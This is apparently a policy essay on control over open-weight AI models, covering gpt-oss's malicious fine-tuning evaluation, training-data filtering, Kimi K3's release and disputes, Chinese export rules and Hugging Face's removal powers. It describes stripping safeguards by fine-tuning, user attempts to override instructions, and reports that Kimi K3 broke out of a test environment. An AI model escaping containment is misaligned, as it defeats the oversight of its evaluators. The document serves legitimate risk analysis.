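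The figures also cover an unusual group, since people use OpenRouter to switch easily between models, and a bank that buys directly from Anthropic does not appear in its data. A falling share can accompany rising use if the whole market is growing. Most people who choose DeepSeek on OpenRouter do not hold its weights. They rely on a company that runs the model for them and, as with WizardLM 2, their only protection is that another host can replace that company.

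Open models may not keep pace with the best hosted ones for this purpose. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider Mythos-level models risky, China will not want them to be open either.

### The same order against published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, it could still have closed its own service and deleted its download page on 12 June, and the government could have pressed American cloud companies to stop running the model. But people would have had three days to copy the weights. WizardLM 2 was public for only a few hours, and users were still downloading it two years later. The order also might not have applied, since the export rules largely exempt published software.

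Publishing Fable 5's weights would also have meant publishing something close to Mythos 5. The two are the same model underneath, so anyone with the weights could have left out Fable 5's classifiers and fine-tuned away much of its remaining tendency to refuse. Lutnick could not then have limited Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic could not have made everyone use the new classifier.

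The order would still have reduced casual use, because a model of this kind probably needs expensive hardware and most people would have used it through a commercial host. It would have done much less to stop the foreign intelligence services that worried the administration, because they can afford their own servers and would have had good reason to download the weights on the first day.

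## gpt-oss (2025): a developer reviews its own irreversible release

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, after postponing the release to run more safety tests. Microsoft's researchers had forgotten to test WizardLM 2 before publishing it, but OpenAI went well beyond routine testing. It trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible, because outsiders could try the same once they had the weights. OpenAI designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided to release the model, so the case is a good example of careful private control.

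### The delay

OpenAI had planned to release the model in mid-July. A few days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark, who praised the model but warned that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning phased out.

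OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late, in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which Microsoft's researchers had also used. OpenAI acknowledged that it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release.

### Training the model to be dangerous

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated possible harm by counting how often the model refused, even though fine-tuning can remove refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all from OpenAI, object that these counts describe only the released version, while an attacker may use an altered one. They therefore made altered versions themselves and measured what those versions could do, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

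The tests used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI first made a version that almost never refused, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI that improves itself. OpenAI left this out of the tests because gpt-oss was far below the dangerous level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to raise it that far.

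OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff, good infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. It used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to look things up with a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to find. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept the hardest challenges for the final test.

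It then compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI hosted and had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI had just treated another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so reaching the threshold was a realistic possibility.

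The High threshold concerns absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless of what other models exist, while the comparison with other open-weight models concerns marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. That is an odd conclusion to draw from irreversibility. A developer that can't correct a mistake later would seem to have more reason to care about absolute risk, since the released copies will stay the same even when the comparison with other models changes.

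### Results

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests, which covered practical know-how that people outside a laboratory rarely pick up, and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On those, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

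Its main weakness was diagnosing failed experiments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can explain what went wrong in a published procedure. The extra training on faulty procedures was not enough to change this.

The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though usually by a small margin. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, a new test based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online. On this test, both the original and the altered gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin. Models cannot have memorised these procedures from the internet, so this result probably deserves more weight than the others. It is somewhat at odds with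 OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do. However, OpenAI had not maliciously fine-tuned the rival models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on the hardest challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a chain of steps. No model succeeded in any network without hints. They failed mostly because they managed their time badly, misused their tools or gave up on promising approaches, and less because of problems specific to hacking.

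OpenAI also found less dramatic faults in its ordinary tests. When asked for facts about people, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability. Senator Blackburn complained about this kind of error in Google's Gemma. The open model was also worse at following a company's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI points out that businesses can fine-tune gpt-oss to be more robust, but each has to do so for its own copy. The company seems to have considered these faults acceptable in a free model.

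### The outside reviewers and the decision

OpenAI showed an early draft of the worst-case paper to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It also gave them unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the team. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. In response to the review, it added the training on faulty procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

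METR (2025) described its part in the review two months after the release. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8. They disagreed more seriously over the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend heavily on one test. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but cannot check whether they should have led to a different decision.

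The review had other limits. OpenAI asked only for recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The first transcripts METR received came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, so it was initially reviewing a method that OpenAI had not yet applied to gpt-oss. METR was also under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, though it removed a comparison with the draft paper at OpenAI's request.

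The reviewers still improved the tests. For example, an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models performed, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. But the reviewers could only recommend changes. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group examined the results and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision, and that the company also considers threat models and available safeguards when it judges overall risk.

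### What such a test can establish

A test of this kind can show that a model is dangerous, in which case the developer can withhold the weights. A reassuring result is harder to interpret. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests "cannot show that" an AI system "is safe".

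The reason is that the tester may have missed a better method, or that nobody has invented it yet. Let C(t) be the most dangerous performance that anyone could get out of gpt-oss with the methods available at time t. If a test on the release date t₀ gives the score S, then, leaving aside errors in the test itself,

S ≤ C(t₀) ≤ C(t) for any later t,

because attackers keep the old methods and gain new ones. The test gives a lower limit on the danger, whereas a developer deciding on an irreversible release would like an upper limit. Tse and colleagues, in their framework for open-weight models, write that tests involving changes to the weights provide tighter upper bounds. That seems too strong. Such tests come closer to the worst case than asking the released model questions, but an attacker may still do better.

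There are two reasons to expect C(t) to grow for gpt-oss. The first is better software. Wallace and colleagues gave the model only simple tools, but they cite research in which software that keeps track of a task and delegates parts of it improved performance. Such software could help with the failures they saw in cybersecurity, such as losing track of time. The second is cheaper computing. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest challenges to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably alert the defenders of a live system, but an attacker searching published code for weaknesses can make them unnoticed, and they will cost less as computing gets cheaper.

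OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the model's cybersecurity score, and none added more than four percentage points. So the score was not obviously the result of careless testing, but OpenAI could only try methods it knew about in 2025.

One reply is that the growth of C(t) matters little if other models improve faster. An attacker will presumably choose the best model available, so the added danger from gpt-oss depends on C(t) − B(t), where B(t) is the most dangerous performance the attacker could get from any other model. New methods usually raise both terms, while new models raise only B(t). By December 2025 DeepSeek had an open-weight model, V3.2-Speciale, that outscored GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model than gpt-oss, on many reasoning tests, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*. Withholding gpt-oss would have made little difference to a capable attacker in 2026.

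For gpt-oss this reply is fairly convincing. It is a weaker basis for a general rule, partly because the result depends on when the developer makes the comparison. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI says they had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer added much. The same weights might have looked like a bigger step a month or two earlier. B(t) can also fall. When the US government had Claude Fable 5 switched off in June 2026, a powerful hosted model became unavailable overnight, while copies of gpt-oss kept working. Hosted models are a poor baseline because they can be withdrawn and their developers can watch for misuse, so OpenAI was right to include open-weight rivals as well as o3.

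The rule also lets risk build up over a series of releases. If every developer publishes any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model on a test of dangerous ability, five releases could raise the best score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and urge developers to consider absolute risk too. They expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer could then truthfully claim that its model added little, even though the model helps a novice make a weapon.

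### Filtering the training data

OpenAI also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew. It removed some hazardous material from the training data, using filters built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, after training both not to refuse. The effect of the data changes was disappointing, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

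Wallace and colleagues suggest that this may be good news, because attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing material. But they also list as a limit of their study that restoring the filtered documents, which they did not try, could make the model more dangerous.

An experiment published the same month had much better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others. A simple program flagged documents that contained two or more terms from a list, such as "pathogen". In the stricter version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the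 milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about biological threats they did much worse, and in one version of the test they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Harmless further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either. This matters because many businesses fine-tune models without meaning to weaken their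 safeguards.

The filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information, as a scientific abstract, along with the question. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, helped against this, but no model withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text may not need much help from the model. That is probably true for a simple fact, but less so for a task that involves combining many documents.

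It is also unclear how far the results apply to a model like gpt-oss. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models that were weak for their size, using multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, while OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least a million dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect that an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good data. Researchers spent over $200,000 making the collection of datasets and tests that the experiment drew on, and truly dangerous data should be harder to assemble.

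It isn't clear why filtering worked so much better here than for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect the details of the filter matter, but say developers publish too little about their filters to compare them properly. One likely difference is strictness, since O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, while OpenAI only halved some of its biology data. Access to a browser may also hide the effect of filtering, because a model can look up information it wasn't trained on.

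Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents. It has done less to stop models from producing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, since these need no rare facts. Cybersecurity is also difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it all would make the model less useful for finding and repairing weaknesses.

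### Newer work on resistance to fine-tuning

Other researchers have tried to make finished models hard to retrain, or to make them forget dangerous knowledge, with poor results so far. Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning" tends to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and that a very small amount of unrelated training has broken leading methods. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. A safeguard of the same strength would therefore leave more at stake in a larger model.

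A method published in July 2026 may be more promising. It separates selected abilities into modules during training, so that a developer can leave some of them out of the release. If this worked for a leading model, a company could publish the weights for general use and keep the module containing knowledge about pathogens on its own servers, where it could check who was using it. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale. Another idea is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised party unlocks it, but nobody has shown this to work for a leading model either. Encryption would also give that party some of the control that people download open weights to avoid.

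### What a thorough assessment now includes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published a few weeks after gpt-oss, adopts OpenAI's basic idea by calling testing under malicious fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. It also recommends filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model, which are its researchers' best guesses for the two most important measures. Full access matters because an auditor who can only ask the model questions cannot find out what it would do after someone changes its weights. METR did not have this access when it reviewed gpt-oss and relied on documents, transcripts and a meeting.

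The framework by Tse and colleagues covers more kinds of change than OpenAI tested. Under it, a developer should consider that people can fine-tune a model, compress it, edit it, merge it with another or train a new one on its answers. The developer should also test again whenever it materially changes the training data, the model's tools or the form of release. METR had also noticed that OpenAI did not ask it to consider whether a company with more money than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publish the result.

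Tse and colleagues also want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They argue that an ability that is barely tolerable in a hosted model, where the developer can watch for abuse, should count as too dangerous in a model that anyone can alter in private. OpenAI applied the same High threshold to gpt-oss as to its hosted products. It partly compensated by testing altered versions of gpt-oss, but a score just below High would still have been less reassuring for gpt-oss than for o3, whose use OpenAI could monitor.

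The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even after others have altered the model. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. The developer should also periodically review whether a series of small increases in risk has made its threshold too lenient, which would address the problem of the five releases that each add 3 points.

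Another part of the framework undermines this. It recommends the most intensive tests for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model well below them in 2026 may be more dangerous than anything that existed in 2024 and would still get a lighter review.

Staged release is probably the most useful addition, because it gives the developer time to decide against publishing the weights. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, gives its GLM-5.3 from August 2026 as an example. It first let selected security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, and the framework does not specify what result would have led it to withhold the weights.

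Outsiders may also find problems that the developer's tests missed, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a hosted stage would reveal some of these before they became permanent. It won't reveal all of them, because attackers have reason to save their best methods until the weights are released, and new methods will keep appearing after the last stage.

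## Kimi K3 (2026): a release that one government opposed and another allowed

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, American officials accused the company of copying abilities from Claude Fable 5 and threatened sanctions. China's government, which had authority over Moonshot, allowed the release. A month earlier, the US government had been able to get Fable 5 switched off because an American company controlled the model. It lacked that power over Moonshot, and once the weights were public, China's government could not have recalled them either.

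### The eleven days before publication

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Caixin Global describes it as the largest open-weight model so far. At launch, it ranked third on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that Moonshot would release the weights on 27 July and that developers could not inspect, modify or run K3 themselves until then. Caixin Global dates the launch to 17 July, probably because of the time difference between China and the United States.

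During those eleven days, Moonshot had the same powers over K3 that Anthropic had used over Fable 5. It could have added safeguards for every user, postponed the release as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or withheld the weights. But it had already promised to release them, and it had commercial reasons to do so. According to Caixin Global, demand was so strong that Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the customers it had to turn away. Moonshot was also reportedly considering listing its shares in Hong Kong within six months, and a widely used open model would help it attract investors.

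Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that China's government certainly has the ability to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers from K3's release that officials did not see it as an unacceptable risk.

Only Moonshot and the Chinese government could have prevented publication. The US government could only discourage it, by threatening Moonshot's business or pressuring American companies that might distribute the model. Hugging Face, where Moonshot posted the weights, could have refused to host them, but Moonshot could then have used its own website or BitTorrent, as Mistral AI had done.

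### What outsiders could test

On 23 July, four days before the release, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The two bodies tested the hosted version of K3, and only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The ExploitBench test measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which the testers considered the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks as of June. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

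The other test simulates a company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

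K3 was a clear step up from other open-weight models. The headline finding, that it performed "significantly below" the latest leading models, is true but compares K3 with hosted models, which are a poor baseline for an open release, as with gpt-oss.

Without the weights, the testers also could not fine-tune K3 to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The scores are therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could get from K3 after 27 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the testers to a selection of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not test whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. Moonshot may have tested for this itself, but it published its technical report together with the weights, so no one could question the report before the release.

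UK AISI planned to run its standard set of cyber tests on K3 once the weights were public. Testers can then conveniently run the model on their own machines, but the results come too late to affect the decision to publish. Moonshot could have avoided this problem by giving the weights to a few testers in confidence during the eleven days. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 had also broken out of one of UK AISI's test environments, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. The July assessment does not mention the breakout, so the testers probably discovered it later.

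### An accusation about copying

On Tuesday 21 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for signs of stolen intellectual property. He also warned that the United States could impose sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) and Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) both reported his remarks that day.

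On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot by name. Bessent repeated his threat more sharply on X the same day, according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). This time he also mentioned the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Caixin Global reports that Bessent spoke only after Kratsios, on 23 July, but it seems to have missed his interview on the 21st and dated the X post by Chinese time.

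Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, using its answers to help develop K3. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports his claims that Moonshot had built an internal platform for this and kept changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used similar hardware in Thailand.

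Some experts doubted that Fable 5 could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. Due to the June shutdown, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days by 16 July. That might be long enough to collect answers for a last round of fine-tuning, but hardly long enough to build most of a model this size.

Moonshot may still have learned from older Claude models. Anthropic had accused it of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These figures come from a competitor, and they do not show how much Claude's answers improved K3. Moonshot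 told a Chinese newspaper in July that its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, but it could have made those changes and also trained on Claude's answers.

China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and any legal basis, and called them hegemonic behaviour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comments in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. The second point has some support. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for a model it released on 15 July. But Moonshot had released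 K2.5 openly, whereas Anthropic's complaint was about fake accounts on a service it controls.

Even if Kratsios was right about everything, K3 was no more dangerous than if Moonshot had trained it entirely on its own data. Safety reviewers assess what a model can do, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and what it adds to the tools people already have. Knowing where the training data came from doesn't tell them any of this. Whether a model infringes someone's rights is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. Sanctions are also a poor response to a dangerous release, because they punish the company without changing the copies people have downloaded.

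Distillation does weaken a developer's control over a hosted model. If Moonshot could reproduce some of Fable 5's abilities in a model it published, Anthropic would gain less from being able to switch Fable 5 off. But this is a reason to test K3 for those abilities, as UK AISI and CAISI had started to do, and the result would matter just as much if Moonshot had developed the abilities on its own.

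Bessent said the administration supported open-source AI but added that "open source is not open season on American IP". The officials' public complaint was about how Moonshot had made K3. Moonshot kept to its publication schedule, though a company might well have delayed to avoid sanctions.

### The open letter

American companies were divided over how Washington should respond. On 24 July, three days before the release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in defence of open models. According to Caixin Global, the letter called them vital for security, innovation and technological autonomy, and asked for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. Twenty-five organisations backed it at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Dell. Amazon, Google and OpenAI apparently joined later, and by 28 July the letter had 132 signatories. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies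 separately opposed sanctions.

Most of these companies stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run the models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers for the same purpose. A ban could force start-ups that build products on Chinese models to pay more for American ones. These interests help explain why fierce competitors signed the same letter, though they don't make its arguments wrong.

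Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with much of the letter but not that open weights inherently make security easier. He worried that people would misuse open models for cyberattacks or biological threats, and that China could gain a lasting military advantage or use more powerful models for repression at home. He called for tighter limits on chip exports, stronger action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for leading models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the matter, since K3 competed with Fable 5 and cost less than a third as much for output text.

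Both sides have a reasonable argument about security. A bank that downloads a model can examine it and use it to look for weaknesses in the bank's own code without showing that code to anyone else. An attacker can also download the model and use it to look for weaknesses, and the developer cannot take it away from the attacker alone. Whether the benefit or the harm is greater depends on what the model can do, so Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests is compatible with the letter's request for targeted rules. American legislators had proposals for government review before release, but a law that binds American developers would not have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing K3.

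### A 1.56-terabyte download

Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. For 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot had already compressed them well below the 8 or 16 bits usual for Llama. The file fits on a 2-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

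Running the model is much harder. It runs quickly only if its weights are in fast memory, and 1.56 terabytes of weights would fill twenty processors with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory needed for the user's text. K3 has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. This reduces the number of calculations, but the rest of the weights still have to be in memory. Webster says that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

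Hardly anyone can run K3 well at home, although people may get a more heavily compressed version to work slowly on cheaper machines. A large company, a university or an intelligence service can afford to buy the equipment, and a criminal group could rent it by the hour. Anyone else can pay a hosting company to run it. On the day of the release, OpenRouter offered K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

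If most people use K3 through hosts, those companies can monitor users and refuse them service, and governments can regulate the hosts. Moonshot also kept some influence over hosts through its licence. A company that sells access to models, and whose revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This requirement could restrain a large cloud provider with a reputation to protect, but it does not apply to smaller hosts and will not stop someone who rents bare processors and loads the weights privately.

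### What Beijing had said and what it later proposed

China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch. He called on countries to encourage open source. Some listeners took this as an endorsement of open-weight releases, but Webster disagrees. He points out that the wording goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's language models, and that Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability". Xi ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster thinks the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

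Beijing let Moonshot publish K3 while it was considering whether to restrict models of that kind. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from Transpacifica, which Webster also writes, discusses a Reuters report from earlier in July about meetings led by the Commerce Ministry and reportedly attended by Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' unnamed sources said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, which might apply only to future models. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported on 22 July that new measures could appear in the next revision of China's export control catalogue.

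It made its proposal on 16 October. The Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures of ability when the company exports it.

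K3 meets the second condition. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts only three other Chinese models that do. It adds that no released Chinese model is thought to have met the first condition, because the largest training runs used about a fifth of the amount it requires.

But the draft would not apply to K3's published weights. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that it planned to exclude technology that had already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). The exemption reflects a practical limit, because a licence controls technology as it leaves the country, and foreigners had held copies of K3 since July. The ministry could order Moonshot to delete its download page, but Transpacifica points out that copies would still be online and that companies might comply only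 as a formality.

The government can still control what Moonshot has not published, such as its training code and next models, but it cannot stop a foreign company from fine-tuning K3 and publishing the result. This is part of the wider problem that many independent parties can release models. ChinaTalk also notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

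The draft would require a licence to export the weights of a listed model, but not to let foreigners use it through an API or app. In June the US Commerce Department had applied export controls even to foreigners who only used Fable 5 through Anthropic's service. The Chinese distinction makes more sense if the aim is to keep the power to withdraw a model, because the developer can still end a foreigner's access to an API.

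It is much less clear that Beijing would refuse an open release. The ministry said that open-sourcing could qualify for an automatic licence, which in most cases would let a company export as soon as it had reported. The government would then know what companies were about to publish, but the process would not necessarily include a safety test. The draft is stricter about some specific dangers, and would ban the export of certain tools that write malicious code and require licences for some that find weaknesses in software. ChinaTalk reads the controls on leading models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property.

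A temporary duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement. Within a week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan (2026) could not verify this independently in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. If the claim is true, the new system was already approving open developers. Public comments closed on 15 November. In late November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the amendments a proposal on 3 December.

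Chinese developers began limiting their releases before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The companies may also have had commercial reasons. Anyone who downloaded K3 in July still has the version with the stronger hacking abilities.

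The US government also turned to future models. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas. A person familiar with the company, quoted in The Business Times, expects that losing all of that capacity would delay its next flagship model, Kimi K4, until about the middle of 2027.

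## Hugging Face (2026): what a hosting platform can still remove

Most people who want an open-weight model download it from Hugging Face, a website where developers and other users upload model files. Moonshot AI posted Kimi K3 there, and OpenAI posted gpt-oss. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site even if the developer objects, so the platform gains some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights. In 2026 a journalist found that Hugging Face had removed one model whose uploader advertised it for cyberattacks, while many similar models stayed up.

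### What the platform controls

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds the weights, the settings for running them and a page describing the model. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026. People can download the files by hand, but they often give the repository's name to a program that downloads the files and keeps them on the user's disk.

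The platform's strongest power is deletion. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company remove anything a user posts "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern about it. The company can also close an account without a reason or a warning. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that the removal clause contains no appeal process, although users can complain under a separate content policy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick faced a stricter requirement when he restricted Claude Fable 5, because he had to cite a regulation and a statute.

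A milder measure is to make people apply before they can download a model. Hugging Face calls these models "gated" and lets each model's authors decide whether to turn gating on. JFrog's *How to download private/gated models from Artifactory using HuggingFace Repositories*, a guide from a software company, explains that applicants must log in and share some information. The authors then approve each request themselves or let the site approve everyone automatically. Automatic approval gives the authors a list of names but keeps hardly anyone out. Manual approval is stricter, but it can't stop an approved user from passing the files on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

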